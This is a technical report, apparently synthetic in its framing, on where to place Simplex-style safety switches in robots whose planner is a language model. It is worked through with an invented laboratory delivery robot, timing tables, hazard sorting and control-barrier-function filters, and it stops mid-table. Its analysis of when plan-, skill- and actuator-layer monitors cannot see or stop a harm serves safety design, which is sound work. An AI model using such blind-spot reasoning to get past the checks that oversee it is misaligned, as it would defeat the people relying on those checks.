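# Where to place the safety switch when a language model plans and a faster controller acts

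## The Simplex design and what a language-model planner changes

Simplex is a way of building control software for machines that can injure people or wreck themselves. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has been able to verify with a simpler one that engineers trust. A third component checks the machine at short intervals and selects which controller runs it. Control engineers proposed the design in the 1990s to try new controllers on safety-critical systems without making the whole system depend on them. Designers of aircraft, drones and robots have used it since. Slagel, White and colleagues note in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* that NASA and the standards body ASTM have each published guidelines on runtime assurance, the wider practice of building in a monitor that can intervene while a system is running.

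Simplex has a new use in robots that take instructions from a language model, which is the kind of capable but unverified component it was designed to contain. But a language model seldom drives motors directly. It produces a step such as "go to room 3" every few seconds, while lower-level software commands the motors tens or hundreds of times a second. The classical safety argument is based on the assumption that the trusted and untrusted controllers do the same job at a similar pace. A designer who adds a language-model planner therefore has to reconsider where to put the switch and what it can still guarantee there.

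### The classical rule

The three parts have many names. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) calls them the high-performance controller, the safe controller and the safety monitor; other authors call the safety monitor the decision module. This report calls the trusted controller the *fallback*. The *monitor* observes the machine and checks whether its behaviour is permissible. A *switch* is a monitor with the authority to transfer control from the untrusted controller to the fallback.

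The Simplex design depends on a set of safe states, S. A state describes the machine in enough detail to judge whether it is safe, including its position, heading, speed and perhaps battery charge. S cannot include every state in which the machine has not yet hit anything. A cart moving at full speed toward a wall one centimetre away has not hit it, but no brake can stop the cart in time. The designer must therefore limit S to *recoverable states*, those from which the fallback can still prevent an accident.

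Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework that they tried out on drones, give the switching rule in exact form. Write Δ for the time between two checks and s for the current state. Write Reach(s, any, t) for the *reachable set*: all the states that the machine can get into within time t, starting from s, whatever commands the untrusted controller sends. Finally, let S₀ be a smaller set inside S. At every check:

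- if the untrusted controller is in charge and Reach(s, any, 2Δ) does not lie wholly inside S, the fallback takes over;
- if the fallback is in charge and s lies in S₀, the untrusted controller gets control back;
- otherwise nothing changes.

The monitor looks two periods ahead so that the fallback, which runs at least once every Δ, has time to act. If a check finds that the machine cannot leave S within 2Δ, then at the next check, one Δ later, the machine still has at least Δ before it could leave. If the monitor looked only one Δ ahead, the next check might find the machine at the very edge of S, with no time left for the fallback to act. In the paper's drone code, the untrusted controller runs every 10 milliseconds, the fallback every 60 and the decision module every 150, so the monitor looks 0.3 seconds ahead.

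Desai and colleagues prove that a machine under this rule never leaves S if four conditions hold. Both controllers must run at least once every Δ, and both must write to the same output channels. The fallback, started anywhere in S, must keep the machine in S for ever. It must be impossible for any controller to take the machine from S₀ out of S within 2Δ, which also prevents control from returning to the fallback immediately after a hand-back. They add a fifth condition, that the fallback brings the machine into S₀ after some finite time, so that the capable controller regains control, but the safety proof doesn't need it.

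The result is attractive because it assumes little about the untrusted controller. The designer needs to know the full range of commands the controller could send, but does not have to analyse its code or training. The same proof therefore applies whether the controller is a neural network, a buggy library or a sound program.

Slagel and colleagues carried out a similar argument in a theorem prover. In their example, a vehicle starts at rest and must stay at least a distance D away from a wall that stands W ahead. The untrusted controller may apply any acceleration up to a limit A, and the fallback brakes at A. The handover condition is that, when the fallback takes over, the vehicle has covered no more than half of the distance W − D and its speed v is no greater than √(A(W − D)). Braking from that maximum speed takes a distance of v²/2A = (W − D)/2, which is the other half. The monitor's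 threshold has to be tighter than the handover condition because the vehicle keeps moving between position samples. They report that they worked out the permissible time between samples while doing the proof.

The guarantee slows the drone somewhat. On a short circuit, Desai and colleagues' drone took 10 seconds on average with the untrusted controller alone (which could collide), 14 with the switch in place and 24 with the fallback alone. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the fallback took over 109 times and averted a possible failure, but there were also 34 crashes. In all of them, the monitor decided correctly, but the fallback did not get processor time soon enough to save the drone. The software ran on an ordinary operating system, and Desai and colleagues believe a real-time one would have prevented these crashes. The guarantee evidently depends on meeting the timing conditions in the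 proof.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a switch for a wheeled parcel robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path on a pavement. Both controllers set a forward speed and a turn rate. From about 1.19 million simulated runs, the team concluded that the fallback would never let the robot stray more than 0.681 metres. The robot can travel 0.05 metres in one control period, so they set the switch to fire at 0.631 metres. They then tested a controller whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a square course it strayed 2.753 metres when it drove alone and at most 0.936 metres with the switch. The second figure is within the 1-metre limit but well above the predicted 0.681, because the course had sharp corners that the simulations did not cover. So even in the classical setting, the guarantee depends on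 the accuracy of the reachable set, which in practice has to be estimated.

### The stack beneath a language model

A robot that takes instructions in words usually has several controllers stacked on one another. The top one, the *planner*, is a language model, often one that also accepts images. It turns an instruction into a *plan*, an ordered list of symbolic steps such as goto(room) or pick(object). Some planners write skill calls or program code instead. A *skill* is a routine that carries out one such step over several seconds. It outputs a trajectory, which is a short stretch of path or a stream of target speeds. A controller below it turns the trajectory into *actuator commands*, the speed, force or position commands sent to a motor or valve in each control cycle. A designer has to choose whether to put a safety check at the plan, skill or actuator layer.

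*Robo-MLT* (2026), a design for robots in medical laboratories, follows this pattern closely. Before the work starts, a vision-language planner composes an ordered sequence of skills from a fixed library. A slow component then tracks which skill is active, and a fast one turns that skill into continuous motion at the robot's control rate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes the same split in several other systems, including Hi Robot, where a high-level model chooses the next step for a low-level policy, and Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, which a separate reasoning model orchestrates.

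Makers publish rates more readily for the lower layers. *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's account of the model that runs its humanoid robot, describes a reasoning layer that interprets the scene and sequences behaviours, a middle layer that outputs joint targets for the whole body 200 times a second, and a bottom layer that sends actuator commands 1,000 times a second. Figure says only that the reasoning layer works slowly. In *DSWAM* (2026), a model for fine manipulation, the fast executor queries the optional planner, when it is on, every 2 seconds and follows the subtask it returns until the next update. The time between planner decisions is the *commitment interval*, during which the machine is committed to the planner's last choice. *ROSA* (2026), a system for running such models in robot factories, puts the ratio at one planner call for every several or several tens of calls to the low-level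 model. It also allows for a separate model that checks the scene for semantic hazards, perhaps once a second, alongside the robot's own low-level protections.

The content passed between the layers matters as much as how often it is passed. *Robo-MLT* and *DSWAM* pass down skills or subtasks that a person can read. Helix 02 passes down latent goals, which are vectors of numbers that only the receiving network can interpret. The main distinction in the survey *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) is between hierarchical models, which produce an intermediate output that people can interpret, and tightly coupled "dual-system" models, which do not. In a dual-system model, a monitor may have no plan to read.

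The language model can also work below the planning layer. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can use camera images to command the robot's hand directly, without task-specific training. It completed 22.48% of tasks on average over 42 simulated tasks, against 19.34% for the best trained robot policy in the comparison. They also warn about latency and cost, and layered designs are still the norm for now.

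The rest of the discussion uses the example of a laboratory delivery robot, a wheeled base with a small arm that fetches bottles and samples and carries them between rooms and benches. The robot is invented, and its numbers are round.

| Layer | What it puts out | How often | For instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | one symbolic step | about every 5 seconds | goto(room 3) |
| Skill | target speed and turn rate, or arm targets | 10 times a second | slow down and bear left at the doorway |
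| Actuator | speed orders to the motors | 100 times a second | left wheel slightly faster than right |

Each planner decision covers about 50 outputs from a skill and 500 commands to each motor. It spans 5 seconds, compared with 2 seconds in *DSWAM* and much longer in *Robo-MLT*, where the planner composes the whole sequence at the start.

### Where the classical proof stops applying

A designer can put a switch at the wheels and treat the planner, the skills and the drive controller as one black box. The box still outputs a motor command 100 times a second, and the fallback can issue motor commands too, so the argument of Desai and colleagues holds much as before. However, the designer can then define S only in terms of position, speed and similar quantities. If the harm lies in the plan itself, for example when the planner sends the robot to the wrong room with the wrong bottle, and the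 designer wants a switch that contains the planner, four assumptions no longer hold.

#### The same kind of command

In the classical design, the fallback can replace the untrusted controller because both send the same kind of numbers to the same channel. A language-model planner outputs steps such as goto(room 3), so a fallback that outputs wheel speeds cannot replace it. The designer may instead supply a fallback that also outputs steps, such as goto(dock), but an unverified skill must then carry out the step, so the trusted part of the system no longer extends to the motors.

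A safety switch can work above the motor level. Desai and colleagues built one to handle low battery on a drone. The untrusted component passes on the current motion plan, and the fallback is a certified planner that lands the drone. This works because both components use the same kind of geometric plan, and because a lower-level switch protects the controller that flies those plans. The steps in a language model's plan are further from geometry than these motion plans are.

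A language-model planner also widens the range of possible commands. Reach(s, any, t) covers every command that the untrusted controller might send. For the parcel robot, that range is a small box, with a speed between 0 and 1 metre per second and a turn rate of at most 0.5 radians per second in either direction. For a planner, the range is every step it might write. A fixed skill library keeps the list of steps finite, so a designer could in principle check it step by step and object by object, but there is no such list if the planner writes code. In both cases, a worst-case analysis will include something disastrous from almost any starting state, so a switch that strictly follows the classical rule would never let the planner work. To get a usable switch, the designer has to inspect the step the planner actually proposed, which gives up the black-box property that was the proof's main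 attraction.

#### The same description of the state

Desai and colleagues note that they implicitly assume the decision module receives enough information to evaluate the safe set and compute what is reachable. They also assume the drone's state estimates are accurate within known bounds. These assumptions are reasonable for a drone among mapped, static obstacles.

The delivery robot's planner works from the text of the instruction, a few images, and a list of where each object is. *DSWAM*'s planner receives the last five camera frames, taken one second apart. The delivery planner's description puts the robot "at bench 2" whether it is stationary or still rolling with its arm out. The drive controller has speeds to the centimetre per second but no information about whether the bottle holds water or acid. A safe set defined in terms of rooms and bottles therefore does not translate into one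 about metres and speeds without further assumptions about what will happen during each step.

So a proof at the plan layer is a proof about symbols. If the object list is stale or the vision system has mistaken one bottle for another, the proof can be valid but rest on a wrong description of the world. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pedestrian missing from the symbolic scene, where reasoning about that scene can be formally correct but physically wrong. A proof that the plan is safe therefore no longer shows the designer that the machine is safe. Someone has to argue separately that the symbols match the world, and for how long they will keep matching it.

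#### The same period

If the planner is the untrusted controller and both controllers must run at least once every Δ, then Δ is at least 5 seconds and the look-ahead is at least 10 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the drone. In 10 seconds a robot at walking pace can reach most of the corridor, so the rule would hardly ever let the planner keep control near people. How bad this is depends on the hazard. Desai and colleagues gave their battery switch a longer period than their collision switch because a battery drains slowly, and 5 seconds may be quick enough for some laboratory hazards.

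The safety proof allows the monitor to run faster than the planner. Desai and colleagues say that the condition on the untrusted controller's period is there to make the handover smooth, and the reachability argument covers any controller, including slow ones. But a faster monitor at the plan layer helps little if it reads only the plan. For 5 seconds it reads the same step, goto(room 3), while the robot sends 500 commands to each wheel and someone wheels a trolley into the doorway. An approval at the plan layer has to hold for everything the skill does until the next decision. The proof doesn't provide such an approval, because its verdicts have to hold only until the next check.

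"About every 5 seconds" is also an average, and the proof requires a maximum. Nesti and colleagues point out that the software and hardware that run neural networks are designed for good average speed, so response times vary a great deal, especially when several networks share one processor. They treat a missed deadline as another reason to switch to the fallback, which is sensible where the fallback can act at once. With a planner, the designer has to choose what the robot should do in the seconds before a late answer arrives, and continuing the last step is one of the choices.

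#### A fallback that can take over at any instant

The proof requires that the fallback keep the machine in S forever, from every state in S and whenever the switch fires. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is nearly true for a cart on wheels: the fallback brakes, and once the cart stops, it hits nothing.

The middle of a skill is often a bad place to stop. Suppose the switch fires while the delivery robot is tipping a bottle over a flask or is halfway through a fire door. Stopping the motors removes the collision hazard but leaves the liquid running or the door propped open. If the fallback is a step such as goto(dock), it can start only once the arm is folded and the bottle upright, so it has to wait until the skill finishes or another routine ends it in an orderly way. That wait may last seconds, and drones in Desai and colleagues' simulations crashed 34 times because a fallback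 started late after a correct decision to switch. Stopping is harder still for a walking humanoid, which has to keep balancing in order to stop. In Helix 02, the layer that handles balance is a neural network trained entirely in simulation, which according to Figure replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code. A designer who wants a trusted fallback for that layer would have to bring one in from elsewhere.

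The handover condition in Slagel and colleagues' framework is well suited to fixing this. Their proof requires the designer to state what must be true when the fallback takes over, and to show that it holds whenever the monitor can fire. One line is enough for a braking car, but the delivery robot needs a condition for every skill, and for every stage of a skill that the switch may interrupt.

When control returns to the capable controller, the plan may be out of date. Jäger and colleagues let their fallback drive for 12.45 seconds before the capable controller may return, the longest the fallback took to settle in the relevant simulations. The delivery robot's planner would be due to make two decisions in that time. It made its current plan when the robot was in the corridor with a bottle in its gripper, and the robot may since have backed into an alcove and set the bottle down. Membership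 of S₀ shows only that the robot is physically fit to resume. The next step in the plan may no longer make sense, so the planner has to be told what happened and plan again.

### A current proposal that leaves the layer open

Researchers still favor the Simplex design. An October 2026 agenda paper by Zheng and thirteen coauthors from universities and industry makes it the runtime layer of a scheme for systems that contain large models. The scheme is meant to separate capability from authority. The learning-enabled controller proposes actions, but it controls the physical machine only while a monitor can confirm the conditions under which that control is acceptable. When the monitor cannot, either a shield blocks or alters the individual action, or a switch gives control to a verified safe controller.

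That account gives good reasons to want a switch, but it does not settle where to put one. Zheng and colleagues use "controller" broadly, for a pipeline that may include perception, the building of a symbolic world model, reasoning, planning and lower-level control. Their monitor may read symbolic facts, uncertainty estimates and execution histories, which belong mostly to the upper layers. Their safe controllers are emergency braking, collision avoidance, a hover or abort mode and driving at restricted speed, most of which act at the lowest layer. On the delivery robot, their scheme would fit a brake that monitors the wheels, a guard that checks each skill before it starts, or a veto over the planner's list of steps. These devices would prevent different accidents, and the classical Simplex guarantee applies only to the brake.

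## Sorting hazards by the layer that can see and stop them

A designer can decide where a switch belongs by considering one hazard at a time. On the delivery robot, a brake at the wheels may protect someone who steps out of a doorway, but it cannot keep the arm from putting two reactive chemicals on the same tray. For each hazard and each layer, the designer has to check whether a monitor there could recognise the danger, whether a switch there could do anything about it, and whether the switch could act soon enough.

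### The three tests

The sight test concerns the information that reaches the monitor, which is a record of what happens at its layer, such as the steps in the plan, the target speeds from a skill or the readings from the motors. Let r(x) be the record of execution x up to the last moment when the fallback could still help. A harm is an *invisible harm* at that layer if some harmful execution x and some harmless execution y have the same record, r(x) = r(y).

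The monitor computes its verdict from the record, so it must give x and y the same verdict. If it approves both, it gives a *false-safe verdict*, an approval of something that leads to harm. If it rejects both, it makes a *false stop*, an intervention against something harmless. More data may fix this, but a better algorithm cannot. For example, a robot's wheels turn the same way whether a corridor is open or closed. If the designer gives the monitor at the wheels the robot's position and a map of closures, the two records differ and the monitor can tell the cases apart, but the robot's safety then depends on someone keeping the map up to date.

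The definition includes only what is recorded up to the last moment when intervening could prevent the harm, because most harms become detectable eventually. For example, a gas sensor can distinguish a dangerous mixture from a harmless one, but only after the chemicals have mixed.

To pass the authority test, a layer must control something that can prevent the harm. A switch at the plan can refuse a step or substitute another, but it cannot apply the brakes. Stopping every motor with a switch at the actuators doesn't help once the liquid is in the wrong flask. Sometimes the only available command makes things worse, such as cutting power to an arm that is holding a bottle upright.

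The time test compares four durations. P is the period between checks, and D is the computing delay between a sensor reading and the fallback's first command. F is the fallback time, meaning how long before the harm the fallback has to start. H is the time from the first sign of danger in the record to the harm, if nothing intervenes. The switch is fast enough if

P + D + F < H.

P counts in full because the first sign may appear just after a check. F can be shorter than the time the fallback takes to finish. For example, a robot that brakes from 1 metre per second at 2 metres per second squared takes half a second to stop but travels only 0.25 metres. At its original speed, it would cover that distance in 0.25 seconds, so F is 0.25 seconds. The designer needs the longest values of P, D and F and the shortest value of H.

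P no longer matters if the robot may not begin a step until the monitor has approved it. The danger in the step cannot develop while the monitor is still computing, so D only delays the robot. This works only for dangers that are already present when the monitor reads the step, not for a trolley that rolls into the doorway three seconds later.

### Sight and authority in the theory of monitors

Sight and authority correspond to two conditions in supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Walter Wonham developed in the 1980s. The theory treats a machine as a source of events, which a supervisor observes. The supervisor can disable some events, called controllable, but not others, such as a breakdown. A specification, meaning a set of permitted event sequences, is *controllable* if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted sequence into a forbidden one. It is *observable* if two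 sequences that look the same to the supervisor never require different decisions about the same next event. Observability fails when the switch cannot detect a harm, and controllability fails when it lacks the authority to stop one. The supervisor in the original theory can only disable events, whereas a robot's fallback can also initiate actions such as braking.

In closely related work on computer security, *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. The paper proved that they can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules against bad events where any violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterward. "Never enter the closed corridor" is a safety property, but "deliver the sample eventually" is not, because any unfinished run might still end in a delivery.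 A switch of this kind can therefore stop the robot from breaking a safety rule but cannot guarantee that it finishes its work.

Such a mechanism cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and can prevent the next one. He gives the example of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. This rule fails the second condition because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the rule counts program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

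*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into an exact condition. It separates the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One example rule forbids a login for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by observing the failure and then blocking logins. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. No monitor can enforce it, because the violation occurs on a clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent. In general, a monitor can enforce a rule only if it can trace every violation to an action that it could have prevented.

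Momentum creates the same problem for a moving robot that time creates for the monitor, because by the moment of contact there is no action left to forbid. The designer has to find the last earlier action that the switch could still have changed, and write the rule about that action. Recoverable states apply this approach to braking. For a battery that will run flat on the way home, that action may be leaving the dock.

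A designer who cannot make a harm visible to the monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but forbids some acceptable runs. For example, a robot that cannot tell open containers from closed ones can carry both slowly. The rule forbids more harmless runs when more of them leave the same record as harmful ones, and in the extreme case it forbids everything, so the robot never moves.

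Neither theory deals with a robot whose layers use different languages and run at different rates. This report combines these ideas into three tests, applies the tests to each layer and sorts the delivery robot's hazards below. No standard prescribes the tests in this form, their use layer by layer or this sorting of hazards.

### The time test in metres

For collisions it is easier to compare distances. Suppose the robot drives at speed v and brakes at rate a. In the worst case it continues at full speed for T = P + D before the brakes act, and then needs v²/2a to stop. The distance it needs to a fixed obstacle is

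d = vT + v²/2a.

If a person walks toward the robot at speed w, the person keeps walking during the reaction time T and during the braking time v/a. The distance becomes

d = vT + v²/2a + w(T + v/a).

The delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The table gives the distance the robot needs when the check is placed at each layer, assuming a person walking at 1.6 metres per second.

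| Layer of the check | Period | Delay | Fixed obstacle | Approaching person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator | 10 ms | 10 ms | 0.27 m | 1.1 m |
| Skill | 100 ms | 100 ms | 0.45 m | 1.6 m |
| Plan | 5 s | 2 s | 7.25 m | 19 m |

All three rows assume the same brakes, which account for 0.25 metres of each figure in the fixed-obstacle column. A faster check at the actuators would shorten the distance in that column by at most 2 centimetres, so better brakes or a lower speed would help more. For a check at the plan, almost all of the distance comes from waiting. Even with no computing delay, the robot would need to be 5.25 metres from a fixed obstacle and about 14 metres from a person.

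A sensor with enough range does not solve this. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a workshop presentation from Amazon Robotics, describes a warehouse robot whose laser scanner has a nominal range of 25 metres, more than 19. But a scanner cannot detect someone behind a closed door, and few places in a laboratory have 19 metres of clear floor in front of the robot.

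#### The formula in the robot standards

The distance to a walking person follows the same reasoning as a formula in ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The specification uses it for *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets it out, the protective distance is

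S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

S_h is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. S_r is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, and S_s is its stopping distance. C allows for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that the standard value for the person's speed is 1.6 metres per second if nobody measures it. The figures in the table leave out C, Z_d and Z_r, so a real robot needs somewhat more room.

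In the same survey's example of a fast reaction, a robot arm moving at 5 metres per second reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within another 100 milliseconds and 50 millimetres. It needs 0.236 metres of separation from a person, before allowances for intrusion and for error in the person's position. The person's walking accounts for 0.166 metres of that.

*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. With the uncertainty terms again at zero, the delivery robot with a check at the actuators can move at up to 0.92 metres per second toward a person 1 metre away, and up to about 0.5 metres per second at half a metre. With a check at the plan, no speed is low enough if the person is within 11.2 metres, because someone can walk that far in the 7 seconds before the robot reacts.

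According to The Robot Report and the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the revised ISO 10218-2 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066. However, the scope of that edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes the mobility of robots on mobile platforms, places open to the public, and hazardous loads such as acids. The formula is therefore a useful comparison for a delivery robot, but this standard does not require it for the robot's driving.

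Stopping time is hard to establish for some machines. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a similar formula from ISO 13855 to place a light curtain beside a humanoid. The humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride, so the paper uses the longest measured stopping time and does not claim a certified distance. The calculation also adds the robot's approach speed to the person's, because the humanoid may walk toward the curtain.

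#### The classical rule over five seconds

These distances assume that the robot drives straight ahead, but the classical Simplex rule accounts for every possible command. Even if the designer shortens the rule's look-ahead from two periods to a single 5-second interval, the robot could drive about 5 metres in any direction, anywhere in a disc of nearly 80 square metres, and would then need another 0.25 metres to stop. The planner may keep control only if the robot could not hit anything in that area. In a corridor 2 metres wide, the walls alone would prevent the planner from keeping control, so the robot would do hardly any work indoors.

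Reachability rules are known to be too cautious in this way, even at high rates. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with a small example that a rule based on recoverable states keeps the machine safe but may switch away from the untrusted controller when it would have done no harm. The paper classifies Desai and colleagues' SOTER framework as safe but not optimal.

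Some of the rules that Miller and colleagues discuss predict only what the untrusted controller would actually do from the current state. This makes the predicted area much smaller, because a robot carrying out goto(room 3) should follow the corridor and stay off the walls. But the designer then has to trust a model of the navigation skill, and that model doesn't predict who will walk into the corridor in the next 5 seconds. By contrast, monitors that measure continuously and compute cautious reachable sets for both the robot and the people around it can let work continue with a person about 0.2 metres away, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

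### Where the list of hazards comes from

Designers can use a hazard analysis to produce the list that the tests need. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, suits layered robots because it treats an accident as a failure of control. It can therefore find accidents in which no component breaks. The *STPA Handbook*, in a chapter by John Thomas, divides the method into four steps:

1. Define the losses that matter, such as an injury or a ruined sample, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. "The robot moves too close to a person" is a hazard, while "brake failure" is only one possible cause.
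2. Draw the control structure, which shows each controller, the commands it sends and the feedback it receives. On the delivery robot, the planner commands the skills, the skills command the drive controller, and the drive controller commands the motors.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because a controller fails to send it, because the controller sends it at all, because it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or ends too soon.
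4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, for example through missing feedback or a mistaken belief about the state of the machine.

Each unsafe control action lists a controller, a command and a context, and links them to a hazard. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brake controller brakes during a normal takeoff. Braking is necessary on landing, so a monitor has to tell takeoff from landing before it can block the dangerous command. The context in each entry therefore shows what a layer must be able to detect to pass the sight test. The listed controller is a good first place to look for authority, and an entry about a late command can supply the deadline for the time test.

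Negri's analysis of an indoor robot lists nine unsafe control actions spread across the robot's layers. Six belong to the motion controller, including a missing or late stop command when a person is within braking distance. One is the path planner's failure to reroute when an outdated map leads the robot into a restricted zone. The other two occur when the perception software reports the robot's surroundings too late or with false confidence. The analysis supports a proposed design that Amazon had not yet tried in the field, so it shows what the method produces but not how well the design works.

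The analysis also shows why a designer should not take the delay D from a single bench test. In one scenario, a warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and latency rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds without any component failing. At Negri's top speed of 2 metres per second, with a person approaching at 1.6, the gap between robot and person closes by another 0.57 metres during the extra delay.

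The control structure should include the switch, because its commands can be unsafe too. Negri's list includes a stop that lasts too long after the software misclassifies an object, and a restart while a person is still 0.8 metres away. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) covers a planned flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation and a safety filter prevents collisions. The team did the analysis before the system was built, to derive its safety requirements. Analysing first also helps designers place a switch, since moving it to another layer is much easier before the system is built.

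STPA cannot prove that a list is complete. The list's quality depends on the people who write it or, increasingly, on the language models that draft it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) takes this trend as its starting point.

### Five hazards for the delivery robot

An analysis of the delivery robot might identify the five hazards below, among others. The entries assume that the monitor at the actuators receives motor readings and distances from a laser scanner. The monitor at the skill has data on what the gripper holds and where the robot is heading. The monitor at the plan receives the steps, the list of objects, the battery charge and a map of the building.

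| Hazard | Plan | Skill | Actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steps out 1.5 m ahead | fails sight and time | narrowly fails time | passes |
| The route crosses a closed corridor | passes if the steps name the route | passes if it has the closure map | fails sight |
| The arm puts incompatible chemicals together | passes if the object list is right | fails sight unless it knows the contents of both bottles | fails sight |
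| The robot carries an open container too fast | fails sight | passes | fails sight |
| The battery cannot cover the return trip | passes | fails sight | fails sight and authority |

The person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so they meet in 0.58 seconds if neither stops. The brakes have to start 0.40 seconds before that. Including period and delay, the switch at the actuators needs 0.42 seconds, which is short enough, but the switch at the skill needs 0.60, which is too long. Cutting the skill's computing delay to 50 milliseconds would bring it just under the limit. The monitor at the plan approves the step before the person is in view, and its next check may come 5 seconds later. If the doorway were only 1 metre ahead, even the switch at the actuators would act too late, so the robot should slow down before it reaches such doorways.

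The closed corridor is a hazard in the route. If the planner writes only goto(room 3) and the navigation skill chooses the route, the step looks the same whether the route is safe or forbidden. The designer can either have the planner name each corridor or put the check at the skill, which has the route in advance. Either way, the robot can wait for approval before setting off. If the corridor closes during the drive, a check at the plan would need at least 7.25 metres between the robot and the barrier.

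With the chemicals, the arm moves the same way whether a bottle holds water or acid, and stopping the motors after the liquids have mixed does not separate them. The monitor at the plan layer can compare the names of the two substances and refuse the step before the arm moves. But if someone has filled a bottle with acid and the object list still records it as water, none of the three layers can detect the hazard, so moving the switch would not help. The laboratory would need another source of information, such as a sensor at the storage shelf, or a rule that keeps such bottles away from the robot.

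Detecting the open-container hazard requires information from two layers. The plan shows that the robot is carrying an open beaker to room 3, but it looks the same whether the robot drives gently or violently. The motor readings show the acceleration, but not the beaker. The skill has access to both the object in the gripper and the target speed, so a check at the skill boundary can cap the speed before the wheels receive it. The skill can instead pass a note about the open container to the monitor at the actuators, which can then detect the harm if the note is correct and arrives before the robot accelerates.

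A low battery leaves far more time to react than the other hazards do. The robot drives about 7 metres during a seven-second reaction, and the designer can add that distance to the reserve for the return trip. The monitor at the plan has both the charge and the distance to the dock, so it can refuse a delivery that would leave too little charge to get back. A monitor at the motors can measure a falling voltage but not the length of the trip home, and it can only command a stop. Stopping may leave the robot stranded in a fire door, which is part of the harm the check has to prevent. Experiments with real planners and controllers show how often such harms get past a switch at the wrong layer. The first case is the switch at the actuators, where the classical guarantee is strongest.

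## Building a switch at the actuators

A switch at the actuators checks the numerical commands sent to the motors. To build one, a designer needs a mathematical definition of safety, a model of how the machine responds to commands, and a rule that decides in every control cycle whether the next command may pass. The delivery robot driving toward an obstacle is a convenient example because two numbers describe its state, the distance p to the obstacle and the speed v at which the robot is approaching it.

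### The safe set and the recoverable states

The designer first writes down what must be true at every moment. For the robot, that is p ≥ 0. The designer then tightens this condition until only recoverable states satisfy it, as Hobbs and colleagues do for the aircraft in their planned flight test. With a as the braking rate, subtracting the stopping distance from the gap gives

h(p, v) = p − v²/2a ≥ 0.

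The value of h is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. At a speed of 1 metre per second, with braking at 2 metres per second squared, h is p − 0.25.

Few machines allow such a short formula. For an arm or a legged robot, engineers approximate the recoverable states, for instance by simulating many runs, as Jäger and colleagues did for their parcel robot, or by training a neural network to compute h. Engineers can formally verify some of these networks before deployment, according to *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems. An approximation should err toward including too few states, because omitting a recoverable state sometimes makes the machine stop needlessly, while including an unrecoverable one means the guarantee fails in that state.

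### Replacing or correcting a command

In each cycle, the monitor predicts where the proposed command would take the machine and evaluates h there. If h would fall below zero, a switching design sends the fallback's command, which for the delivery robot is full braking. Hobbs and colleagues call a design *latched* if the fallback then keeps control until the machine meets a set criterion. In an unlatched design, control can switch back and forth from one cycle to the next.

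A safety filter instead makes the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. Engineers often build one from a *control barrier function*. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The filter passes only commands that satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

- h(x) is the safety margin, which is zero at the edge of the safe set.
- f(x) is how the state would change if the command were zero, and g(x) is how strongly the command affects it.
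- ∇h(x), the gradient of h, converts changes in the state into changes in the margin. The first two terms together give the rate at which the margin grows or shrinks.
- α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. It limits how fast the margin may shrink.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the margin may shrink quickly far from the edge but must not shrink at the edge. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available command satisfies this condition. Of the commands that satisfy it, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed command u_des by minimising ‖u − u_des‖². The condition is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve within a control cycle.

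For the delivery robot, let u be the acceleration. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so h changes at rate −v − (v/a)u. With α(h) = γh, the condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

The table applies this rule at 1 metre per second with γ set to 2 per second.

| Gap | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
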